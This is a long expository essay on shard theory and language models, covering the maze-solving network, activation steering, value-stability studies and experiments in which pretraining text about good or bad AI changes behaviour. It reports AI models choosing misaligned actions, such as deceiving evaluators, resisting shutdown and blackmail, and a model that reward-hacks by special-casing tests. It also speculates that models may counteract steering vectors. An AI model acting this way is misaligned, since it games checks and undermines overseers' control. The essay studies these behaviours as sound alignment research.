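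Byrnes also contrasts imitating people with learning from reward in a world that contains them. A Go program that learned only by playing against humans, with a reward for winning, would be influenced by its opponents in everything it learned. But it would learn to exploit their weaknesses, sometimes with strategies they would never have thought of, rather than to play like them or do what they want. A model that learned to predict the same opponents' moves would reproduce their style, including their blunders.

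This matters for whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. Byrnes argues that when people in ordinary text are nice, they usually stay nice as circumstances change, so a model that imitates them mostly inherits lasting niceness. Rewarding nice behaviour, however, strengthens lasting niceness and niceness that would end as soon as betrayal became worthwhile equally.

In 2025 Byrnes estimated that imitation accounts for about 99% of why language models behave competently. As an illustration, Byrnes guessed that a model has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem with random weights, a 0.1% chance after pretraining and a 30% chance after all later training. Pretraining would then multiply the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards by 300. These numbers are invented, but they fit the worked example, in which reward is slow to teach what a model hardly ever does.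 Byrnes warned that the 99% estimate might fail if reinforcement learning grew enough. If it is roughly right, a theory about how reward builds behaviour leaves out most of what makes a language model competent.

The best reply to Byrnes is compatible with nearly all of his argument. The argument counts strongly against the reward-on-top extension of shard theory, which likens pretraining to the brain's predictive learning, because pretraining does change what the model does. But it also makes pretraining look more like the brain's *reward* learning. Reward makes a person more likely to act in a certain way in similar situations, and a prediction update does the same to a language model. It can have this effect because the model's predictions and actions share a single output, which is the oddity Byrnes points out.

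Byrnes concedes part of this in *Foom & Doom 2*. Because desires underlie human behaviour, a model that learns to reproduce the behaviour also picks up some of what produces it: "Human-like desires, habits, and beliefs come along for the ride". This is close to the version of shard theory in which values come from prediction.

People and language models may also differ a little less than Byrnes suggests. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, proposes that children learn to add partly by predicting what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". If so, people learn procedures as well as facts through prediction. But a child who can add still needs a reason to do it, and Byrnes would trace that reason to reward.

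The reply is weakest on outcomes. The baby's rewards all came from getting juice, whatever route she took to it, so her juice shard could come to favour new routes. The letters in the training text share courteous wording, but no update depended on whether that wording had the effect the writer wanted.

Prediction might still teach a model to keep track of outcomes, because people write with outcomes in mind. If a tenant writes a letter to get a deposit back, a model that represents this aim will predict the next paragraph better, and training will strengthen the representation. When the model writes as that tenant, the same representation could steer the letter towards recovering the deposit. This would be goal-directed behaviour without reward, but the goal would be the tenant's. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the model would keep any such goal when it writes as somebody else.

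### Whether models want to predict accurately

Pope claims that GPT-4 doesn't aim at a low loss, the measure of prediction error that pretraining reduces, though he told Filan that some very odd prompt might be an exception. His claim parallels the argument that a learner trained with reward needn't aim at reward.

The argument applies well to pretraining. While a model is predicting "patience", the active computations concern letters, landlords and polite phrases. The training program calculates the loss afterwards and never includes it in the model's input. The robot in Turner's example might see someone press the reward button, but pretraining gives a model no comparable evidence of the loss.

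Alexander describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters already in the line as positions on spiral-like curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. These computations involve characters and line lengths and don't appear to refer to error. Line-breaking is a very small task, so this is only weak evidence about what the model does on other tasks.

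Low loss alone can't show whether a model aims at accuracy, because a model that did and one that was merely accurate would make the same predictions on the training text. They should differ when they generate their own text. A model that aimed to make its future predictions accurate would have a reason to steer towards text that is easy to predict, such as endless repetition or the alphabet. In pretraining, the model's output didn't affect the text it was given next, so steering could never have reduced the loss, and training had no successful steering to strengthen.

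Shard theory therefore predicts that a base model, sampled at its own probabilities, won't seek out predictable text. Repetitive output alone wouldn't refute this prediction, because accumulated mistakes could also cause repetition.

Turner's exception for learners already thinking about reward when it arrives also applies here. Training text now includes much about language models and their losses, so a base model probably has the concept of loss. When a passage is about a language model's output, thinking about what would minimise that model's loss could improve the prediction, and the update would strengthen that thinking. Such thinking helps with few other passages, so the result should be a narrow disposition rather than a general aim.

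The exception matters more when a model is trained to predict through actual reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, the model reasons about what the next token will be and receives a reward if it is right. Thoughts about how to predict correctly are therefore active when training strengthens whatever preceded the reward. Pope and Turner's argument implies that a model trained this way is more likely than an ordinary base model to come to care about accurate prediction.

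## Looking for shards inside networks, from a maze solver to language models

If shards exist anywhere, they should exist in a network that learned only from reward. In 2023 Turner's team looked for them in such a network, which steers a mouse through a maze. The team then tried one of its methods on language models, including base models that had never been trained with reward.

### What the mouse learned

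The mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze that contains one piece of cheese. At each step the network receives an image of the whole maze and moves the mouse one square or leaves it where it is. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by giving it a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached the cheese. During training the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. After training on 100,000 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time. Turner's team wanted to know what the mouse would do when the cheese was somewhere else.

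Reward had strengthened moves towards cheese that was usually close to the mouse and always close to the top right corner. If shard theory is right, cheese should attract the mouse most in similar situations. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether cheese that looks close attracts the mouse more, even when the walking distance is the same. Cheese behind a wall might be two squares away in a straight line but twenty steps away through the maze. Only the number of steps would matter to an agent that had simply learned to collect reward as soon as possible.

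Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran the network in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the corner, fewer steps from the fork, or closer to the fork in a straight line.

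The first two effects held up well when the team checked them. The third, which Turner had predicted, is less certain. Straight-line and walking distance are strongly correlated (0.89), and in a second batch of 10,000 runs the statistical model did just as well without straight-line distance.

People who weren't relying on shard theory also predicted much of this. The team published its questions before its results, and in the replies to *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, several readers expected the mouse to head for the top right unless the cheese was nearby. One also expected straight-line distance to matter more than walking distance. This reader had talked to the team and may have picked up hints, but explained the prediction by the network's design. A convolutional network like this one applies the same small filters to every part of the picture, so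 it handles nearby things more easily than long routes.

Turner concluded more generally that the mouse had several goals, each stronger in some situations than in others, because it didn't consistently go to either the cheese or the top right. If training had selected a single goal that earned full reward, the mouse should always have gone for the cheese, since just going to the top right block often wouldn't have earned anything. The second goal is hard to define, however. The mouse often stopped well short of the corner, and *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of the same network, found that it had no clear preferred direction near the middle of a maze with no walls and no cheese.

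### Redirecting the mouse

About halfway through the network, its activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) form 128 grids called channels, each a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. To check what these 11 did, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

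They then set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the usual route to the top right. Turner estimated offhand that editing all 11 channels would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time, and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

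In another experiment the team recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference, which they called the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations throughout a run, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it had no effect.

One reader asked why the 11 channels should count as a motivation to seek cheese when they might only hold the network's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location also changes what it pursues, and that any motivation will look like ordinary computation once someone takes it apart. That is probably true, but the evidence suggests the reader's explanation is right for the cheese vector. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in roughly the same place. This makes sense if subtracting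 the vector hides the cheese at that spot, whereas a vector that reduced the mouse's interest in cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

Peli Grietzer, who found the first of the channels, had a better argument for shards, based on channels that looked alike but had different effects. Editing channel 55 could attract the mouse to many parts of the maze, while editing channel 42 could attract it to only some. Each channel might therefore feed a separate computation that steers the mouse toward cheese under slightly different conditions, which is what Pope and Turner meant by a subshard.

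*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a layer's activations, to detect whether there was cheese in the maze. Given enough activations, they succeeded almost perfectly in most layers, and were still right 90% of the time at the output, wherever the mouse was. But the cheese changed the mouse's direction only when the mouse was nearby, and its effect on the later layers faded once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal. The network thus represented the cheese even when the cheese didn't affect the mouse's direction. If there is a cheese shard, it includes whatever makes the later layers use this information only when the mouse is near the cheese.

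### Steering a base model

In January 2023, when the cheese vector had worked on only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that a similar method could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) then tried such a method on language models in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.

They started with two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the second set from the first. The result is a steering vector. To use it, they ran the model on a new prompt, added the vector to the activations at the same layer and let the remaining layers continue as usual:

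$$h' = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-})$$

Here *h* is the model's activations on the new prompt, *h₊* and *h₋* are its activations on the two contrasting prompts, and *c* sets the strength of the change. The weights stay the same. The model normally continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Most of the detailed tests used GPT-2-XL, a base model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of its continuations that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. The steered model also predicted real sentences about weddings better than before, and other sentences about as well. The vector therefore seems to have had much the same effect as an earlier mention of a wedding, without damaging the rest of the model.

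This is good evidence that training on prediction alone can produce directions that influence what a model writes, but it doesn't show that GPT-2-XL values weddings. In a test of something closer to a value, steering OPT, another base model, lowered the average toxicity of its text from 0.134 to 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1, but also made the text less fluent.

Later work found steering much less reliable than these results suggest. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested a much wider range of behaviours and found that, for every one, the effect varied greatly between inputs. On some inputs, the vector pushed the model the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared seven types of prompt for building vectors. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual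 inputs, and vectors meant for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions. In a thesis, Braun (2026) found steering more reliable when the example pairs used to build a vector all differed in a similar direction, and when the vector clearly separated examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite.

Turner also found limits to steering. Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors to make Google's Gemini 1.5 models, which are post-trained, answer more truthfully. Scores on a truthfulness test rose by more than 10%. But after Google updated the models, the vectors no longer did better than well-chosen prompts, and the project ended.

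Steering may be unreliable because many behaviours have no single direction for a vector to capture, which fits Braun's results. Shards could also explain it, though less simply. If a politeness computation competes with others that are active in different contexts, the same push should succeed in some contexts and fail in others. But we can learn little about shards from these failures unless someone predicts in advance where they will occur. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum discussion, speculates that future models may detect a steering vector and counteract it, as people sometimes do with the effects of a drug, which would make failures even harder to interpret.

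### A concept or a shard?

Adding a vector shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model uses that direction on its own. Removing it is a better test, because removal has an effect only if the model was using it. Removing the cheese vector changed the network's behavior, even though adding it did nothing. The wedding experiment only added a vector, so it didn't test whether the model uses that direction on its own.

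Even removing a direction can give misleading evidence of a shard. Suppose a base model has to continue a tenant's courteous reply to a landlord's rude letter. To predict the reply well, the model should represent the landlord's rudeness, but this shouldn't make the reply rude. If the reply refers to the landlord's tone, removing a direction that tracks that tone will change the reply, even though the direction is only a concept. A direction whose removal makes the reply itself brusque would be a better candidate for a politeness shard. But it might still be part of the model's representation of the tenant as a persona, a rival explanation that doesn't need separate shards.

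Pope has suggested that base models may be full of contextual influences. Pope tentatively guesses that a language model works like "a fuzzy key-value lookup table" over a vast number of mostly shallow patterns. Each pattern would respond to text that resembles the text it applies to and add its prediction to a running total, and the model's next token would depend on that total. In the letter to the landlord, one pattern might respond to "thank you for your", another to formal letters and a third to complaints about heating.

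Pope had two reasons for this. First, research on deep networks suggested that they behave like enormous collections of fairly short paths, and a short path can hold a simple pattern. Second, if the patterns used an internal code that the model had to translate into tokens, the network would have to repeat the translation in very many places, which would be wasteful.

This is close to Lang's formula for combining bids. If Pope is right, base models easily meet the functional definition of a shard, but so does the pattern that closes a bracket, so the definition would need something more to pick out values. Pope's account is also probably incomplete. Claude's way of predicting line breaks, for example, looks more like calculation than lookup. Pope was also describing models from before developers trained them to reason at length before answering. Even a shallow lookup could support a long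 argument if the model writes down each step and reads it back.

A post from 1 April 2023 announcing that researchers have found all 46 shards in GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model, is an April Fools' joke.

### Sorting shards by the updates that made them

Drori's proposal to find shards by clustering reinforcement learning updates would partly address the bracket problem, because it would ignore patterns that reward had never shaped. But the method faces obstacles besides memory. Each update contains one number for every weight in the model, so the autoencoder that sorts the updates could become too large to train. The updates also might not break down into a manageable number of recurring patterns.

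*Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, by Drori, suggests working with a small part of the model, or training the autoencoder while reinforcement learning is still running, so that the autoencoder only has to store the latest updates. Drori also cites a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning updates to language models are very sparse, which may make them easier to break down. The maze network would be an easier place to start, since it has only 3.5 million weights and researchers already know much about what it does. If the method works, it should find some patterns that affect how the mouse pursues nearby cheese and others that affect how the mouse heads for the corner.

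A base model has no reinforcement learning updates to sort, but one could sort its prediction updates instead. Each cluster would then group passages that taught the model similar things, such as courteous endings to letters, French verb endings, the dates of battles or closing brackets. The clusters would catalogue what the model had learned from text without separating its values from its knowledge.

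Reinforcement learning updates have a milder form of the same problem. Rewarding a model for solving equations will presumably produce clusters for algebra, which is a skill and not a value. Drori's definition identifies which computations came from similar rewards, but someone still has to test whether those computations make the model favour anything.

Clustering weight updates from both pretraining and reward in the same model could be more informative. If rewarding polite answers changes the weights in much the same way as pretraining on courteous letters did, then reward has strengthened a disposition the model had already learned from prediction. If the pattern of changes matches nothing from pretraining, reward has probably added something new.

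### How far models' values depend on context

Other researchers start with the values that models express and ask how stable those values are. Many use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, which includes benevolence, power, achievement, security and tradition.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether a model expresses a value in the same way with and without a prompt telling it to. They mainly used post-trained models from the Qwen and Llama families. They collected answers to 26,334 questions from real conversations, once with no special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. For each condition, they computed a steering vector from the difference between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't, calling the first vector "intrinsic" and the second "prompted".

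The two kinds of vector partly overlapped. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the intrinsic vector raised scores on an English values questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale, and adding the prompted vector raised them by 2.44. After the researchers removed from each vector the part that lay along the other, the intrinsic vector raised scores by only 0.23 points, while the prompted one still raised them by 1.31. The remaining parts of the prompted vectors were similar across all ten values, which suggests that they largely represented a general tendency to follow instructions.

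The vectors also changed the model's behavior in a test based on text adventure games. The power vector made it seek power more often and break more ethical rules, while the benevolence vector did the opposite.

The most shard-like finding is that individual neurons specific to the intrinsic form of achievement responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even when the text didn't name achievement. Neurons specific to the prompted form tended to respond to obvious keywords. The intrinsic neurons sound like contextually activated influences, although an automated method produced the descriptions of what they respond to. These models had been through post-training, so we can't tell from this result whether the neurons got this role from prediction or from reward.

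Han and colleagues also found that the directions for the ten values roughly reproduced Schwartz's map, in which compatible values are neighbours and conflicting ones lie on opposite sides. This fits Millidge's view that models learn from text how values relate to one another, which a model could do without holding any of those values.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of context on a larger scale, with 150,000 queries to each of 106 base and post-trained models. Some of the prompts placed the model in a situation involving money, social norms, danger to the community or social rank, at different levels of pressure. The values of power, stimulation and hedonism changed most with the situation, while benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) hardly changed. When models reasoned step by step before answering, their overall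 sensitivity to the situation fell by about 12%, though sensitivity to danger rose by 13%.

A value that changes with the situation can still be hard to change on purpose. Zhang and colleagues looked for the least demanding way to shift each of ten values towards a target in two post-trained models, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A prompt was enough for six values in the Llama model and seven in the Qwen model. Power needed further training in both, although it was among the values that changed most with the situation.

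Direct comparisons between base and post-trained models are more informative about pretraining. In all three pairs that Zhang and colleagues plotted (from the Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families), instruction tuning made the model's answers less scattered and shifted their average. One would expect the base model's wider scatter if it has learned to answer as many different people would. The study also found that answers became less scattered between GPT-2 and GPT-5, but GPT-5, unlike GPT-2, is post-trained, which could account for much of the difference.

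These results show that expressed values depend on context, some values much more than others. They are weaker evidence for shards, because the prompts described a person in a situation before asking the question. A model that predicts how such a person would answer will change its answers when the description changes, whatever its own dispositions are. Unlike Turner's team with the mouse, the study also didn't try to predict from the training data which situations would activate which values.

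In the 2025 paper *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models, mostly post-trained ones, to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then checked how well a single utility function could account for each model's choices, and found that it fitted larger models better. This seems at first to conflict with shard theory, which explains behaviour by competing influences.

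There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The model has to pick one of the two outcomes and can't answer that they are impossible to compare, so it may have some of these preferences only because it was forced to choose. More importantly for shard theory, a model that chooses consistently in one setting may still choose differently in another. Udell's binge drinkers might rank outcomes consistently at home, with sobriety near the top, and still order a drink at the bar. To distinguish shards from a single utility function, researchers would have to ask for the same choices in several settings and predict beforehand, from the model's training, where the answers would change.

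## How the content of pretraining text shapes later behaviour

Researchers can choose a language model's pretraining text. If learning to predict text instils dispositions, they should be able to predict the model's behaviour from that text, even after post-training. For example, adding many courteous letters should make a model more courteous. Shard theory also implies that the extra letters would affect the letters the model writes more than its comments in computer code. On the reward-on-top version, models given identical post-training should have much the same values even if their pretraining text differed.

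### Labelling text as good or bad

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) was an early attempt to shape dispositions during pretraining. Its methods scored text by how well it matched human preferences, for example by how offensive it was. One method, filtering, kept the best-scoring 25% of documents and trained the model on them four times over. Another, conditional training, used both good and bad text, with each sentence labelled as good or bad. The model learned to predict both kinds, and a user could then prompt it with the "good" label to get good text.

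Conditional training worked best. Models trained this way throughout pretraining wrote much less offensive text than models given ordinary pretraining and then 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens of conditional training.

Pope had welcomed this kind of pretraining as closer to the lifelong reward that brains receive, but the comparison with reward fits filtering better than it fits conditional training, which worked best. Filtering acts like a reward of 1 for the text it keeps and 0 for the text it drops, although people, not the model, wrote the text. Conditional training is ordinary prediction with a label as extra context, so it pushes the model towards offensive sentences just as it does towards good ones, as long as the "bad" label comes before the offensive ones.

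Pope's comparison does fit the end result of conditional training. Conditional training teaches a model to write text conditional on that text getting a high score, which is how Pope describes reinforcement learning, but it doesn't reward anything the model does.

It also leaves the unwanted disposition in place. In the discussion of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a reader asked what the models wrote after the "bad" label, and one of the researchers answered that they hadn't studied this systematically. The reader suggested deleting the label before releasing a model, so that nobody could easily switch the model to its bad mode.

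### Self-fulfilling misalignment

In March 2025 Turner suggested that ordinary pretraining text might already be giving models bad dispositions. The internet contains many stories, essays and research papers in which AI systems deceive people, seize power or resist shutdown. Turner used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model will behave badly because it has learned to predict bad behaviour from AIs.

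The proposed mechanism resembles how a shard forms. When a model predicts a passage about a deceptive AI, the update may strengthen computations that connect AI with deception. If a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, those computations activate and influence its behaviour. The text does not have to show the model how to answer a user. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, where a model learns a claim from its training text and acts on it in a very different setting.

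Some readers objected that a sufficiently capable AI would discover deception whatever it had read. Turner replied that this missed the point, because reading "AI deceives" might make a model more inclined to deceive. In shard theory's terms, the hypothesis was about the model's values, and the objection addressed only its world model. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real.

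Some earlier evidence came from Anthropic, which found in 2025 that training a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) induced reward hacking. The experiment controlled for the effects of training on short synthetic documents and of seeing words related to reward hacking, to isolate the effect of what the documents claimed. But it used a large volume of such text, and scattered mentions in ordinary pretraining might have a much smaller effect.

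### The alignment pretraining experiment

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test in pretraining itself. It compares four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differ only in the text about AI they were trained on.

To measure behaviour, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with the help of another language model. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The misaligned action would usually help an AI with almost any aim, for example by protecting it from shutdown. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an AI, and scored how often it picked the misaligned action. To reduce the effect of wording, they used four formats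 and put the answers in both orders.

Other language models then wrote documents based on 2,671 of the questions. Each document showed an AI choosing either well or badly in a similar situation, and explained why it had rejected the alternative. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to situations that the documents hadn't been written for.

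The baseline model was trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then on 50 billion more in midtraining, a final stage of pretraining that uses longer and better documents. A second model was trained on the same mixture with most text about AI filtered out. The last two were trained on the ordinary mixture plus about 1% synthetic documents, which were all about well-behaved AI for one model and all about badly behaved AI for the other.

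All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the share of misaligned choices. In the tests after post-training, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, questions with matching documents | Post-trained, textbook questions |
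|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The two sets of added documents covered the same situations but differed in what the AI did, so the gap between 9% and 51% can't come only from training on more text about AI. It's less clear why filtering helped. The keyword filter removed 9.3% of the web documents, and its most common triggers included technical terms such as "machine learning". The model may have improved because it was trained on fewer stories about bad AI, or because it learned less about what an AI would do.

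The post-training results count against the strict reward-on-top version, since identical post-training left one model at 34% and another at 9%. But the safety examples in that post-training were mostly about harmful requests from users, whereas the questions were about deception and power-seeking by the AI. Post-training that addressed those behaviours more directly might have narrowed the gap further. OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size with its own pretraining and post-training, scored 8% with the same prompt and without these documents.

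The model pretrained on text about bad behaviour was also less misaligned than the baseline after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. That may be right, but if adding such text can either increase or reduce misalignment, the final result is hard to predict from the text alone.

### When the text comes, and how far its influence spreads

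The timing of the documents made a large difference. In some models, Tice and colleagues added the synthetic documents only at the end, mixed equally with ordinary text in a final billion tokens. This used about a tenth as much synthetic text, yet changed the base models more. Misaligned choices fell to 1% with good examples and rose to 73.5% with bad ones. After post-training, with no special prompt, the figures were 15% and 46%, against 35% for the baseline. The effect of bad examples could therefore last through post-training, provided they came late in pretraining.

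This supports shard theory's claim that dispositions depend on the course of training, although here the text used last in training mattered most, while the theory stresses the lasting influence of early habits. It remains unexplained why the model trained on bad examples throughout became much less misaligned at the start of midtraining, even though the proportion of those examples had not changed.

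The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the good examples influenced the model's behaviour beyond the situations they described. But these questions had the same format and covered much the same risks, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. On a standard personality test, traits such as openness and extraversion barely differed between the models. Good examples did lower the base model's scores for psychopathy and for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, but post-training removed most of these differences.

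Tice and colleagues trained a model on old novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, with a cheerful, loyal AI companion added. These stories improved the model's choices much less than documents about specific dilemmas did. They suggest that the stories spent too many tokens on plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-weight model couldn't generalise from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes decisions. Shard theory offers a similar explanation, since the situations in the stories, such as helping Huck down the river, have little in common with decisions such as how to design a successor AI.

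The good examples also did not protect the models from bad ones later. After training on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. By contrast, training on Python code and multiple-choice questions left the models' scores roughly where they were after post-training.

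### Replications and failures in 2026

Results with larger models were more mixed. In March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Between pretraining and post-training, one copy was trained on 340 million tokens of the good examples, a second on the same amount of the bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, partly by reinforcement learning, with no safety training that might obscure the effect.

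On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. The gap was smaller still on the textbook questions. In chat tests, which covered deceptive answers to real users and a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones usually scored about the same. The first did better on blackmail but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. In agentic tests, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies didn't differ significantly.

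In the chat tests, both copies trained on text about AI behaved at least as well as the one that wasn't. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AI in the text behaves. If so, the effect is less specific than Turner's hypothesis implies. The result is also limited because the scenarios were fictional and all of one kind, and OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

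*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented world to test whether text can determine how a model interprets later examples. The model assigns trading crews to voyages, and can either follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or pick the cheapest crews. One model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. The researchers then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether fairness or price mattered.

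When the two choices later differed, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, trained first on text about profit-seeking dispatchers and then on the same examples, chose the cheapest crews 92% of the time. Only the earlier text differed between the models, so the result clearly supports the idea that text influences dispositions.

But the effect was easy to undo. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the fair one, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, it still answered questions about the charter correctly and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before.

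The charter's influence also spread only weakly to rules that the model had read about but hadn't seen in its later examples. In GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, reading about the charter raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%. In a 27-billion-weight Gemma model, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described in general terms how AIs obey those two rules instead of showing AIs obeying them. In a second experiment, with a fictional version of Python, the later examples made models less likely to use rules that the examples left out.

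Most conditions had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the effects of text also varied in other 2026 results. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) found that documents setting out principles for an AI reduced a tendency to blackmail that later training had introduced. Other improvements faded after that training, especially when the model faced pressure or a conflict between values. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now says the method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model has been through commercial post-training.

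### Passing on a habit without the bad outcome

These experiments all added text in which someone behaves well or badly. Another experiment suggests that a model can also pick up a bad disposition from text in which every example ends well. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (August 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming tasks in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The model could pass that test only by hacking, which here meant writing a special case for it.

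The experiment had three steps, which Azarbal and colleagues call re-contextualization:

1. A prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers threw out all the hacks, checking the rest with another language model and by hand. This left 146 honest solutions, together with the reasoning that had led to them.
3. They trained the model on these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

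On new tasks of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before training. When the researchers kept the original prompt during training, it hacked less.

The training was supervised fine-tuning, although the post says it "reinforced" honest answers. The researchers selected solutions and trained GPT-4o-mini to reproduce them, but gave it no reward while it worked. Because the model had written these solutions itself, the process resembles one round of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for honest solutions and 0 for hacks. However, training on the same 146 solutions also made GPT-4o hack more, even though GPT-4o hadn't written them.

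The model probably learned from the reasoning as well as the answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and in about a third the model said it intended to pass them. In one, it considered a workaround for the incorrect tests but then wrote the correct program. Training made this kind of reasoning more likely, and on later tasks it sometimes led to a hack. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, did so less after training, but still more than when the researchers kept the prompt. For these models, the honest answers seem to have had more effect than the suspicious reasoning.

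Turner called the result "a win for the frame of 'reward reinforces previous computations'" and said this view had helped predict it. Some readers thought this gave shard theory too much credit, since people had worried long before 2022 that training might reward good behaviour done for bad reasons. Another reader pointed out that training on written reasoning strengthens whatever computation makes those tokens more probable, which could be different from the computation that originally produced them.

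That distinction matters even more for pretraining, where people wrote most of the text. The experiment supports the weaker claim that training on text can pass on ways of thinking as well as conclusions. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also trained a model on the answers without the reasoning, which they agreed would be a useful test. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, found that the effect also works in the other direction. When the prompts used to generate responses differed in a suitable way from those used in training, models learned less of the bad behaviour that a flawed reward would otherwise have taught them.

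### Shards, or character in general?

These experiments support the broad claim that training text shapes a model's character, although later training can easily override this effect. Shard theory makes the more specific claim that training creates separate influences, which become active in the contexts that formed them.

Some of the results fit shard theory well. OpenAI found that the documents' influence faded as the tests became less like the documents. In the trading experiment, 164 examples reversed what the model did when assigning crews but hardly changed what it said about the charter in conversation. A person with one overall ranking of fairness and profit should give the same answer in both settings. It would be less surprising for training to change only one of two influences that had formed in different contexts.

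But nearly any account of machine learning predicts that training has the most effect on tasks similar to the training examples. Shard theory would have gained more support if someone had used it to predict beforehand how far each effect would spread, but nobody did. The persona explanation also fits, if the model learned from the documents how a character called "the AI assistant" behaves.

Other results are harder for shard theory to explain. If each update strengthens whatever made the text more probable, training on text about AIs that deceive should make deception more likely in similar situations. This happened in the base models on the original questions. It is much less clear why the same kind of text should improve behaviour in chat, or why one model improved at the start of midtraining while still being trained on bad examples. Emergent misalignment is also hard to explain, because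 training on a few thousand pieces of bad medical advice should form an influence that is mostly active in conversations about health, yet the model also misbehaves in unrelated conversations.

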